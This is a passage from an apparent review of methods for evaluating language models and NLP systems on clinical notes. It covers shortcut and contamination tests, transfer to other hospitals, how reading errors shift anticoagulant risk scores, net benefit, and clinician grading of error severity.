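Another way to avoid the scoring problem is to have the model choose from a list of answers. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) does this for 967 patients with one to five discharge summaries each. Each conversation has about eight questions on the patient's care, and after each question the model must also pick the sections that support its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions here too, and one clinician reviewed each conversation.

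GPT-5.4 chose the right answer 98% of the time, the right source 88% of the time, and both 87.4% of the time. It got everything right in only 38% of conversations, mostly because each conversation required several correct results. About eight independent tries with an 87.4% success rate would all succeed in about 33% of conversations.

Kim and colleagues also had 23 other models answer 200 of the conversations in free text, with GPT-5.4 as judge. The models' scores correlated at 0.95 with their multiple-choice scores on the content questions, so the cheaper multiple-choice format ranks models in nearly the same order. The correlation doesn't show that models score equally high in both formats. On BRIE, GPT-5.4 covered only 67% to 75% of the reference facts. BRIE uses different records and questions, but the task also differs, because a list of options already contains the facts that a model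 writing its own answer might leave out.

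## Testing for shortcuts, memorized answers and failure at other hospitals

Answer options are one of several things that can raise a score without any reading. The wording of a question can reveal the answer, the test items may have been in the model's training data, and a system may have learned patterns specific to one hospital. Researchers check for these problems by rerunning the system on altered items or different notes.

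### Hiding the note

The simplest check is to hide the note and measure how well the program still scores. The best-known result concerns MedNLI, a benchmark of inference between sentences. Its designers took statements from the medical-history sections of MIMIC notes and asked physicians to write some sentences about each one that were definitely true, some that were possibly true and some that were definitely false. A program sees the statement and one of these sentences, and has to decide which kind of sentence it is. For the statement "TIA in 2017, clopidogrel stopped after rash", a physician might have written "He has had a cerebrovascular event" (definitely true), "He smokes" (possibly true) and "He has no neurological history" (definitely false).

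Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, trained a simple word-based classifier that used only the physicians' sentences, not the notes. It still scored 62.6 on the test set, where guessing would score 33.3. It did best on the false sentences, recognizing 73% of them.

The physicians' writing habits explain this. To write something false about an intensive-care patient, they often denied the condition or said the patient was healthy, with phrases such as "normal heart rhythm" or "no history of falls". Of the items that fit this pattern, 84% were false. For a possibly true sentence, they often named a plausible cause, such as smoking, and 58% of the items that fit this pattern were possibly true. For a true sentence, they tended to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin, but only 45% of the items that fit this pattern were true. Herlihy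 and Rudinger point out that busy experts have good reason to write sentences that are correct but trivial.

They then filtered the benchmark. A program trained 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the data, tested them on the rest, and set aside items that more than 75% of the classifiers got right. It repeated this until only a hard subset remained. On the hard test items, the classifier that never saw the notes scored 0.40, down from 0.63, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.37. Much of that drop results from the method itself, because the filter removes the items that simple classifiers can solve. The filter also discards some fair questions, since a program should be able to tell that "He has no neurological history" contradicts a transient ischemic attack (TIA).

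A high score for the blind classifier raises the baseline for judging other models. A model that scores 81 on MedNLI is about 70% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, but only halfway from the blind classifier's score to a perfect score. The blind classifier's high score doesn't prove that better models use the same shortcuts.

Newer benchmarks need the same check. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 154,834 emergency visits from MIMIC and asked models to name the diagnoses from what the record held at admission. The team trained a small model for the task, and it reached an F1 of 0.51. When they hid everything except the patient's demographics and the stated reason for the visit, F1 fell to 0.34. The rest of the record helped, but the model kept two thirds of its score without it. Some of that remaining score is legitimate, because a complaint such as chest pain narrows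 the possible diagnoses. However, the stated reason can also contain the answer. In the paper's example record, it is "SAH, Transfer", and the correct diagnosis is subarachnoid hemorrhage, which doctors abbreviate as SAH.

Li and colleagues also separated the diagnoses that the record states word for word (43%) from those that a reader has to infer. They report that LLMs without extra training found 37% to 65% of the stated diagnoses and only 3% to 31% of the inferred ones. These figures are inconsistent with the overall recall of 83% reported elsewhere in the paper for one of the same models, Claude Opus 4.8. LLMs may plausibly find stated diagnoses more often than inferred ones, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

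### Changing one fact at a time

Hiding the whole note shows whether a model uses the text, but not whether it uses the right part. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, split written cases into separate findings, gave five small open models different combinations of them, and recorded how strongly each model preferred each diagnosis. Medical reviewers then examined 130 of the stronger effects and judged 11 invalid, all from a group of effects that involved absent findings. For example, "no recent travel" increased support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. The sample deliberately included suspicious effects, so 11 in 130 is not an error rate. The cases were also structured descriptions rather than notes.

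The same approach would work for the man with the old letter. The question is "Has he ever had a stroke or TIA?"

| Change to his record | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, a TIA in early 2017 |
| Remove the father's stroke | The same |
| Put the entries in a different order, with their dates | The same |
| Replace "Father had stroke at 70" with "Stroke at 55" | Yes, a TIA in early 2017 and a stroke at 55 |
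| Remove the 2017 letter | None recorded |

A program that answered yes because of the father's stroke would pass the first row and fail the second. Designers should give credit only when a program gets both the original and the altered version right. If they alter every record in a yes-or-no test so that the correct answer flips, a program that always repeats its original answer will get half of the single items right but none of the pairs. A clinician should check the altered records too, because another note may still mention the fact the designers removed.

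### Concepts missing from the training data

Test sets usually repeat much of what a program saw in training, which hides how well it handles anything new. In *Robust Benchmarking for Machine Learning of Clinical Entity Extraction*, Agrawal, O'Connell and colleagues (2020) examined the ten best entries in a 2019 shared task run by n2c2, the successor to i2b2. The task was normalization, which means linking phrases from discharge summaries to codes in a medical vocabulary. The programs trained on 50 summaries and were scored on 50 others.

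| Test phrases | Number | Best accuracy | Average of the ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,925 | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| The 100 most common concepts | 1,891 | 95.3% | 91.1% |
| Concepts absent from the training data | 2,067 | 69.3% | 61.3% |
| Phrases that more often mean something else | 114 | 7.0% | 2.3% |

The averages imply that the systems got about 90% right when the concept had occurred in training and 61% when it had not. Results were worse still for the phrases in the last row. In the training notes, "pt" meant prothrombin time (a clotting test) 15 times, physical therapy once and a pulse in the ankle once. A program that always chose the clotting test would be right 88% of the time without reading the context. These phrases make up less than 2% of the test, so getting every one right would have raised the best overall score by only about 1.5 points.

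Some of the errors were trivial. For example, all ten systems linked "tube feeds" to the code for a tube-feeding diet, but the label was the code for tube feeding of a patient. So the true gap between familiar and new concepts is probably smaller than the table shows.

These systems are now outdated, and the analysis of them is hard to repeat with LLMs. Agrawal and colleagues could check which concepts appeared in the 50 training summaries. Developers of the leading LLMs don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs that a model was trained on a test.

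### Looking for memorized test items

Contamination means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data. Researchers can test for it by giving a model the first half of a text and checking whether it continues with the real second half. Li and colleagues did this with 200 MIMIC radiology reports, each cut off halfway through the findings. Radiologists use many stock phrases, so the team also compared each continuation with a random report from the same collection.

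On Li and colleagues' measure of exact ten-token matches, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 3.2%, while the random reports gave zero for both. Nemotron, an open model, had no such matches. The longest match was twelve tokens, short enough that it could be a stock phrase, and the samples for the two commercial models were small. They conclude that the result doesn't establish memorization or rule out earlier exposure.

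*MedFact* (2025) reports the same kind of test on a new collection of Chinese medical texts, which are not patient notes. The models' continuations had almost no words in common with the originals. This suggests that the models had not memorized the texts word for word, but a model can learn an answer from a text without being able to recite it.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested for memorization of medical exam questions by showing twelve models only the answer options and asking them to write the question. Another LLM judged whether the result matched the original. The best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, succeeded for about a quarter of the questions. On average, the models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the others. Even if memorization caused that whole difference, it would add only about 2 points to the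 total score of a model that could reconstruct a quarter of the test.

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that familiarity with the questions does not account for most of the models' success. Their evidence supports this, but it could overstate or understate familiarity. A model can sometimes guess a question it has not seen from unusual options, and it can also remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

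Removing the answer options had a much larger effect. On 2,576 questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they had to write their own answers. Blind guessing explains little of this drop. A model that could answer 76% of the questions without options and guessed among four options on the rest would score 82%, so it would lose only about 6 points when the options were removed. Most of the drop must have other causes, such as models no longer being able to recognize the right answer in a list or rule out wrong ones. Some questions may also have several reasonable answers when no options are given.

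Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 questions. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 93% to 84%. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't, fell from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues interpret such drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns. But the new version is also harder, because a model has to reject every other option instead of choosing the best one. The six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the two reasoning models lost the least, so current models may do better.

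None of these exam results shows how much contamination affects scores on clinical notes. The safest protection is to test on material that no developer could have seen, such as a hospital's unpublished records or, as in BRIE, new questions about recent admissions.

### Taking the system to another hospital

A program can pass all these checks and still depend on how staff at one hospital write their notes. External validation means testing it on patients from a hospital or time period that its developers did not use.

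Negation is the classic example. NegEx, a set of hand-written rules from 2001, looks for words such as "no" and "denies" near the name of a condition. It worked so well in published tests that many researchers considered the problem solved. In *Negation's Not Solved* (2014), Wu, Miller and colleagues ran it on four collections of labeled text. They also tested their own model on each collection, after training it either on the other three or on separate text from the same collection.

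| Test collection | Share of items negated | F1 of NegEx | F1 of model trained elsewhere | F1 of model trained on the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx test set (Pittsburgh notes) | 20.7% | 0.953 | 0.699 | – |
| i2b2/VA 2010 (three hospital groups) | 19.5% | 0.821 | 0.839 | 0.936 |
| MiPACQ (notes, doctors' questions and encyclopedia articles) | 9.2% | 0.713 | 0.691 | 0.736 |
| SHARP (radiology and breast cancer notes) | 4.2% | 0.623 | 0.790 | 0.935 |

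The last column gives the score of a model trained on the same collection, as a control. On MiPACQ, even that model reached only 0.736, so NegEx's low score there mainly reflects difficult text. On SHARP, the locally trained model scored 0.935, so the task was feasible and NegEx's rules had transferred badly.

Part of NegEx's fall on SHARP comes from lower prevalence, though, because negated items were about five times rarer there than in the Pittsburgh notes. If NegEx had kept the same recall and false-positive rate, its F1 would still have fallen from 0.95 to about 0.85 (assuming equal precision and recall on the Pittsburgh notes), which is nearly a third of the whole drop. Wu and colleagues published only F1 for these tests, so readers can't tell whether the rules missed negations or marked items as negated when they weren't. The SHARP test set also had only 48 negated items.

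More training data from elsewhere did not solve the problem. A model trained on a fifth of the i2b2/VA data did about as well on outside collections as one trained on all of it. Wu and colleagues found that labeling some local text or adapting the rules to it was the most reliable remedy. Two later tools, NegBio and NegBERT, had the same weakness on radiology reports, according to *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*.

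### Home and away results for language models

Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, measured the effects of both place and time. They trained several models to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, and then tested them elsewhere without retraining. These are the results for MedLlama2, a medical model with 7 billion parameters:

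| Test records | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, 2019–2021 | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.774 |
| Same hospital, late 2024 | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.737 |
| Second hospital, 2021–2022 | 0.659 | 0.579 | 0.616 |

F1 fell about four times as much with the change of hospital as with the passage of time, and recall fell more than precision. BERT, an older type of model, did far worse, with an F1 of 0.466 at the original hospital and 0.115 at the second. The late 2024 score may be slightly too high, because those records came from a trial in which some of the coders saw suggestions from similar models. If the suggestions influenced the coders, their labels would be closer to what such models produce.

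*Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between hospitals farther apart. The team trained four small medical models on American notes from i2b2 and n2c2, then applied them to notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. F1 for finding medical concepts fell by at least 15%. Training on local notes instead raised it by 7.5% to 15%, although the team had only 200 labeled notes and kept a fifth of them for testing.

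GPT-3.5, which the team used without extra training, was the exception and did better on the Pakistani notes than on the American ones. One likely reason is that it had not learned one dataset's labeling habits, so its performance depended less on them. But all five models are old, and this one result doesn't establish that today's general models work equally well everywhere.

A large model trained for a particular task can still do poorly on text from a new source. In *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was trained to classify passages of clinical text and reached a weighted F1 of 0.94 on familiar material. On 227 passages from newborn intensive care, it scored 0.60, only 4 points better than the same model without the training. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026), a smaller model transferred better than a larger one. After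 training on MIMIC discharge summaries, BERT removed identifying details from another source's referral notes with precision and recall near 0.99, while the much larger Qwen-7B lost almost 30 points.

These studies show that models trained on one hospital's labels often do worse elsewhere, but none compares the leading general models of late 2026 on the same reading task at several hospitals. A hospital that wants to use one of these models for anticoagulant decisions still has to test it on its own records.

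### Why scores fall

Differences in templates and sections are one cause of failure at other hospitals. In the Taiwanese study, more than half of the home hospital's summaries had all five of the sections that coders relied on most. Summaries at the second hospital usually had three of them, and operation notes and pathology reports were much less common there. A model that had learned to find a diagnosis in the pathology section would often have found that section missing. The second hospital's summaries all fitted within the model's length limit, so length was not the problem.

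Different types of notes also have to be read differently. *Practical Considerations for Developing Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tamang, Humbert-Droz and colleagues, 2023) contrasts discharge summaries, which usually have full sentences and clear sections, with intensive-care notes full of unlabeled numbers. Performance can also vary within a single type of document. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* cites a test of NegEx on pathology reports in which precision ranged from 19% to 84%, depending on the section. Abbreviations also cause errors, since a program that has learned "pt" as prothrombin time will make many mistakes in a rehabilitation clinic.

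The mix of patients can change the score even if the program reads equally well. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* describes a test on reports from outside the main campus. Their conclusions were about a third shorter than those at the main campus, and most heart conditions were rarer. The model did only slightly worse on the outside reports, with an average F1 of 0.78 for finding conditions. But two of the 31 conditions never occurred in these reports, so the test provides no evidence about those two.

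A difference in annotation rules can look like a failure of the system. The most extreme case is in *SHIELD* (2026), which compares programs that remove identifying details from notes. On one dataset, the program built for that dataset found 99% of the items labeled "hospital", while a program trained on the SHIELD notes found 2%. The SHIELD-trained program still found 94% of dates and 99% of phone numbers. The two datasets define the hospital category differently, so the 2% doesn't show that the program can't recognize hospital names.

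Wu and colleagues found a milder example in the i2b2/VA rules, which count "afebrile" as a negated fever. The other three collections don't, because no separate word such as "no" marks the negation. Words and abbreviations of this kind made up 8.3% of the negated items. A program that missed all of them and made no other mistakes would have an F1 of about 0.96, so this rule explains only a small part of NegEx's drop to 0.82.

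Researchers can best avoid such confusion by labeling the outside notes under the original rules. For the external test of MedSlice, a program that divides notes into sections, one annotator labeled 50 notes from a San Francisco hospital using the project's existing codebook. If the outside notes already have labels, researchers can review a sample of the apparent errors and count how many come only from differences in the rules. For the anticoagulant benchmark, one hospital might count a suspected TIA as a TIA and another might not, so the same answer can't match both hospitals' labels.

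### Testing on later notes

Notes also change within one hospital as staff, templates and treatments change. Tamang and colleagues report that the average note in an American registry of rheumatology practices grew from 16 words in 2010 to 35 in 2018. They recommend testing programs repeatedly after deployment, since good results on old notes may not last.

To estimate this effect before deployment, developers can train on earlier notes and test on those from the most recent months. They should check the dates first, because some notes in the rheumatology registry were dated as early as 1800 and as late as 8018. They should also use different patients in the two periods. Clinicians copy text forward, so a patient's 2026 note may repeat sentences that the program learned from the same patient's 2024 note, and the program could again score well from memory.

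## Working out which reading errors change treatment

Testing a program on a hospital's own recent notes shows how often it misreads them, but not how many of those mistakes would change a patient's treatment. To find out, researchers have to work out how each error would affect the treatment decision. This is fairly easy for anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation, because doctors base much of the decision on a simple point score.

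### From a misread line to the stroke-risk score

The current European Society of Cardiology guideline, ESC (2024), uses CHA₂DS₂-VA, which is CHA₂DS₂-VASc without the point for female sex. The table shows this score for the man with the old letter, with and without his TIA.

| Component | Points available | If the program finds the TIA | If it misses the TIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
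| Hypertension | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Age 75 or over | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier stroke, TIA or clot in an artery | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Vascular disease | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 0 |

The ESC recommends an anticoagulant at a score of 2 or more and advises doctors to consider one at a score of 1. One missed line therefore changes the advice from treating the man to not treating him. American doctors would reach the same result, since men qualify for an anticoagulant at 2 points on CHA₂DS₂-VASc and women at 3, according to AAFP's *Management of Atrial Fibrillation*, a summary of the American guideline. However, the ESC describes the predictive value of such scores as generally modest, so wrong advice won't always lead to a stroke.

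Other errors do not change the treatment. If the program finds the TIA but wrongly records hypertension, the man scores 3 instead of 2 and the advice stays the same. F1 counts the false hypertension and the missed TIA as one error each.

The false hypertension would matter more if the program had also missed the TIA. The man would then score 1, and his doctor would have to consider an anticoagulant. Researchers are still studying how much patients at intermediate risk benefit from anticoagulants. In a randomized trial from August 2026, summarized by the medical reference service epocrates, major bleeding affected 0.3% of such patients with an anticoagulant and 0.5% without. The investigators thought these patients might benefit, but the trial had too few events for a precise estimate. An error that moves a score between 0 and 1 is therefore hard to classify as harmful or harmless.

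A program can also read a fact correctly but score it wrongly. A patient treated for high blood pressure gets the hypertension point on CHA₂DS₂-VA, but gets the one on HAS-BLED, the bleeding-risk score, only if systolic pressure is above 160. Roeschl and colleagues found that LLMs often gave the HAS-BLED point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled. A reference label of just "hypertension: yes" is therefore correct for CHA₂DS₂-VA but misleading for HAS-BLED.

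The facts a program reads worst are not always the ones that matter most. When Ferreira Santos and colleagues tested eleven models on invented patients, the traditional risk factor with the lowest F1 (0.88) was a diagnosis of abnormal blood fats. The ten-year risk score they used takes measured fat levels instead, so a mistake about the diagnosis could not change the score. Smoking, which does enter the score, had an F1 of 0.94.

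### How errors accumulate

The anticoagulant decision depends on at least seven facts that may appear only in the notes: heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, an earlier stroke or TIA, vascular disease, an earlier major bleed and a mechanical heart valve. If a program gets each fact right for 95% of patients and its errors are independent, the share of patients for whom it gets all seven right is

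0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

So three patients in ten have at least one error.

Errors are rarely independent, because a program that cannot open old letters may miss several facts about the same patient. Suppose a program gets each of seven facts right for 95% of patients. All seven would be right for 95% of patients if the errors all fell on the same people, but for only 65% if no patient had more than one error. In a more realistic case, 10% of patients have long, confusing records, and the program gets each fact right 68% of the time for them and 98% of the time for everyone else. The average for each fact is still 95%, but all seven are right for about 79% of patients. Among those with long records, 93% have at least one error.

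The Berlin study gives real values for this calculation. The models' mean accuracy across the components of CHA₂DS₂-VASc was 0.917 when they worked out the whole score from the letter, and 0.974 when they only extracted facts, following detailed instructions from experts. The score has seven components if age counts once. If errors were independent, all seven would be right for about 55% of patients when the models worked out the whole score and 83% when they only extracted facts.

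Many of these errors leave the advice unchanged because the score stays on the same side of the threshold. The proportion that do varies by patient. In the next table, the program takes age from the structured data and reads the other five facts in the European score from the notes, each with 95% accuracy and independent errors, so every patient has a 23% chance of at least one error.

| Patient | True score | Chance that the score falls on the wrong side of 2 |
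|---|---|---|
| Aged 77, hypertension | 3 | 0% |
| Aged 60, earlier TIA (the man with the old letter) | 2 | 4.9% |
| Aged 60, no risk factors | 0 | 6.3% |
| Aged 67, no other risk factors | 1 | 23% |

The 77-year-old gets two points for age alone, so no reading error can bring the score below 2. The 67-year-old gets one point for age, so any condition the program wrongly records brings the score to 2. The calculation assumes that the program adds false conditions as often as it misses real ones. If it rarely added any, the last two figures would be much lower.

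When errors are correlated, fewer patients get a wrong score, but each wrong score is further off. Take a 60-year-old with heart failure and diabetes, who scores 2. If the program misses each condition 5% of the time independently, and never reports one that is absent, the score is too low in almost 10% of such patients, usually by one point. If it still misses each condition 5% of the time but always misses both together, the score is too low in 5% of them, and each of those patients scores 0.

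A benchmark should therefore report how many patients would get different advice, as well as the accuracy for each fact. Roeschl and colleagues did this by comparing scores below 2 with scores of 2 or more. The system correctly identified the 11 patients whose need for an anticoagulant the doctors' scores had missed, and two others who might not have needed one, so the advice changed for 13 of 142 patients (9%).

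### Net benefit

Counting changes in advice treats a missed bleed and a false alarm as equally bad. Net benefit, the measure that Assel and Vickers recommend instead of F1, weights them by their consequences. It requires a value for p, the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile:

net benefit = true positives / patients − (false positives / patients) × p / (1 − p)

The weight follows from the definition of p as the probability of the condition at which the expected good and harm of acting are equal. If acting does good b for a patient who has the condition and harm h to one who doesn't, then pb = (1 − p)h, so h/b = p/(1 − p). Each false positive therefore cancels the good done by p/(1 − p) true positives.

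Systems A and B had the same F1 but made different errors. Among 1,000 patients, A found 90 of 100 major bleeds with 30 false alarms, and B found 72 with 4 false alarms. If a reported bleed only prompts the doctor to open the old notes, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. A doctor willing to check ten records to find one bleed has a p of 0.1. If the doctor would withhold the anticoagulant without checking, a false alarm could leave a patient unprotected against stroke, and p might be 0.6.

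| p | Weight of a false positive | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 0.072 |
| 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

At p = 0.1, A's net benefit is 0.090 − 0.030 × 0.11, or 0.087, equivalent to finding 87 bleeds per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. A is better at this threshold and B is better at 0.6. They are equal when the weight is 18/26, the ratio of A's extra bleeds found to its extra false alarms. This corresponds to a p of about 0.41, half of their shared F1 of 0.818. Any two systems with the same F1, tested on the same patients, have equal net benefit when p is half that F1. Calling A and B equally good therefore assumes a p of about 0.41, which may not suit the decision.

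Net benefit also allows a comparison with not using the program. If doctors checked the old notes of all 1,000 patients, they would find every bleed but would also check 900 records that contain none. Relying on A is better unless p is below about 0.011, which means that doctors would be willing to open about 88 records to find one bleed. Acting on a system's reports does more harm than good once p exceeds the system's precision, which is 0.75 for A.

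The result applies only where bleeds are about as common as in the test. In the clinic where 1% of patients have had a major bleed, B has the higher net benefit even at p = 0.1 (0.0067 against 0.0053), because A's false alarms far outnumber its true positives.

Someone also has to choose p, and guidelines sometimes help. The ESC notes that most stroke-risk scores set the threshold for an anticoagulant at a yearly risk of 0.6% to 1.0%. At 1%, doctors accept treating 99 patients who would not have had a clot or stroke that year for each one who would. For smaller steps, such as opening an old letter, a hospital has to choose its own value, and its doctors may disagree. The formula also counts every major bleed equally, although a bleed inside the skull may matter more to the decision than one in the stomach. Researchers can calculate net benefit separately for each type of bleed, with a different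 p.

### Clinicians' grades for errors

Most facts in a record aren't used in a formula, so researchers have to ask clinicians how much an error matters. Few have done so. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analyzed the risks to patients.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* had an oncologist grade errors about breast cancer. Its best model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 1,664 questions about 183 patients, and an automatic grader marked 78 of the answers wrong. The oncologist, who had six years of experience in breast cancer, checked these 78 against the records without seeing the reference labels.

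| Oncologist's verdict | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after all | 15 | 0.9% |
| Clinically insignificant error, unlikely to affect judgment or care | 15 | 0.9% |
| Clinically significant error, which could influence diagnosis, treatment or management | 48 | 2.9% |

About three quarters of the real errors were clinically significant. The model made clinically significant errors on 2.9% of questions, and there were about nine questions per patient. If the errors were independent, about 23% of patients would have at least one. In 16 cases, the model answered one version of a question correctly but made a clinically significant error on a differently worded version with the same meaning.

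The true rate may be higher than 2.9%. The oncologist wrote the reference labels and reviewed only answers that differed from them, so any mistake shared by the model and the label went undetected. The team dropped the 12.6% of labels on which the oncologist's two readings, two months apart, disagreed, and those questions were probably among the hardest. The records were short, with a median of 1,792 words, and contained only information relevant to breast cancer.

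Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, graded both invented and omitted content. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations, most of them mock, and recruited 50 doctors to check the notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The researchers classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

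| | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Major errors per note (calculated) | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that inventions are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true per error, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major inventions. The two percentages in the second row are hard to compare because one is a share of note sentences and the other is a share of transcript sentences, many of which a good note should leave out.

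Two members of the team then rated the major errors on a five-level severity scale adapted from medical-device safety. The scale runs from minor, such as a brief upset for one patient, to catastrophic, such as the death of several patients. They combined this rating with how often such errors occurred. If the missed TIA led to a permanently disabling stroke, it would rate at the fourth level because it would harm one patient. The same flaw in a program that reads thousands of records could harm many patients, which would raise the rating to the fifth level.

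The team used the grades to improve its instructions to GPT-4, and one version produced no major omissions and two major inventions in 25 notes. This is weak evidence of safety because the team had refined the instructions on the same consultations, and seeing no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% of notes. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, and the first instructions they tested came from its product. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

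### Disagreement about severity

In the Finnish study, one person judged how serious each error was. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* describes an eight-level scale from no potential for harm to potential for death. Here too, a single emergency physician applied the scale, so there is no way to tell whether a second would have given the same grades.

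People grading the same errors can disagree widely. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists grade the severity of 572 wrong answer options. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.18, only a little better than chance. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of answers about bone stress injuries, reviewers agreed less about potential harm than about anything else they rated. The paper attributes this to the lack of standard criteria and the role of individual clinical judgment.

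Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*. A panel of eight experts defined 14 kinds of error in LLM-written discharge summaries, with five-point scales for how often each occurs, how severe it is and how easily a reader would detect it. Reviewers applied the scales to 36 summaries in two rounds. Their agreement improved between rounds and was good for severity and detectability. But the 36 summaries covered only four patients, so the reviewers may have learned to agree only about those patients.

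Rating detectability separately is useful because a severe error does less harm if the doctor is sure to notice it. For example, the doctor would probably correct a summary that gave the man's age as 6.

Graders should also agree more easily if the question names a decision, such as "Would this error change whether the patient gets an anticoagulant?" That question is much narrower than "How harmful is this error?", which requires them to imagine everything that might follow. When a point score determines the decision, a program can answer the question by recalculating the score.

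### Benchmarks with many possible uses

Designers of a general benchmark can object that they don't know how hospitals will use the facts. The rash the man developed on clopidogrel doesn't affect his stroke-risk score, but it would matter a great deal if another doctor prescribed the drug again. Asgari and colleagues make a similar point about summaries, where how much to leave out depends on the context and the reader. If each error had a fixed weight, the total score would suit one use but mislead hospitals with another.

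This is a good argument against a single weighted score, but designers can still publish the number of true positives, false positives and false negatives for each fact. A hospital can then choose its own p, adjust for how common the condition is among its patients, and calculate net benefit for its decision.

Publishing results for each fact also keeps a benchmark useful when the rules change. According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), US quality measures from 2026 call for doctors to record a validated stroke-risk score every year. epocrates reports that validated scores other than CHA₂DS₂-VASc now count. A program can recalculate the advice for a new score from labels for the separate facts, as long as those labels cover everything the score needs. If the labels give only the final advice, clinicians may have to relabel the benchmark for each new score.

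How often the advice would be wrong depends on which errors affect the same patient, so error totals for each fact are not enough to calculate it. Benchmark designers should therefore publish each system's answers patient by patient or, where privacy rules prevent this, let hospitals run the calculation on those answers.

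## Testing treatment recommendations on real patient cases

For the anticoagulant decision, an ordinary program can turn extracted facts into advice because the guideline supplies a point score. Most treatment decisions have no such score. Some systems therefore read the whole case and recommend a treatment themselves, and researchers who test them need a standard for which treatment was right. They usually use the treatment the patient's doctors gave, a guideline, or the judgment of an expert panel. The same recommendation can be right by one standard and wrong by another.

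### Agreement with the patient's doctors

The treatment given is easy to collect because it is already in the record, but it includes the doctors' mistakes. Suppose the man with the old letter went home without an anticoagulant because his 2026 notes had "PMH nil". The reference label would then be "no anticoagulant", and a system that found the TIA and recommended an anticoagulant would be marked wrong. In the Berlin stroke-risk study, only the system identified that 11 patients needed an anticoagulant, and a test of agreement with the doctors would have counted those 11 cases as errors.

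IBM's Watson for Oncology is the best-known case of agreement being used as evidence of quality. Doctors at a New York cancer center had trained it to sort cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar et al., 2018) compared it with the tumor board of a hospital in Bengaluru on 638 breast cancers and reported 93% agreement. Two design choices raised this figure. The board's treatment counted as a match even if Watson had only listed it for consideration. The board also reviewed only the cases of disagreement a second time, which raised agreement from 73% to 93%. The second review was reasonable because new treatments had appeared since the original decisions, and the board did not see Watson's answers, but reviewing only the disagreements could raise agreement and never lower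 it.

Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested Watson at a Chinese hospital and found that its agreement with doctors ranged from 96% for ovarian cancer to 12% for stomach cancer. Chinese doctors often treat stomach cancer with different drugs than American doctors do, so it is impossible to tell from the 12% alone whether Watson or the doctors were right.

In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. In one test on an invented patient with lung cancer and severe bleeding, Watson suggested a drug that carries a warning about severe bleeding. According to the documents, the errors came from training on a small number of invented cases. Watson could make such errors and still have a high agreement rate, because most patients in a typical sample need standard treatment and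 a dangerous recommendation for a rare patient barely changes the average. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022.

### Guidelines as the yardstick

Scoring treatment recommendations against guidelines avoids counting one doctor's oversight as the correct answer. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) scores drug orders for 355 patients this way, including the orders their own doctors wrote. Averaged over the drug categories, the doctors' orders followed the guidelines 81.4% of the time, compared with 79.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, working as an agent, and 88.2% for a system called Decision2Care. A system that copied the doctors exactly would score 100% for agreement with them and 81.4% for following guidelines.

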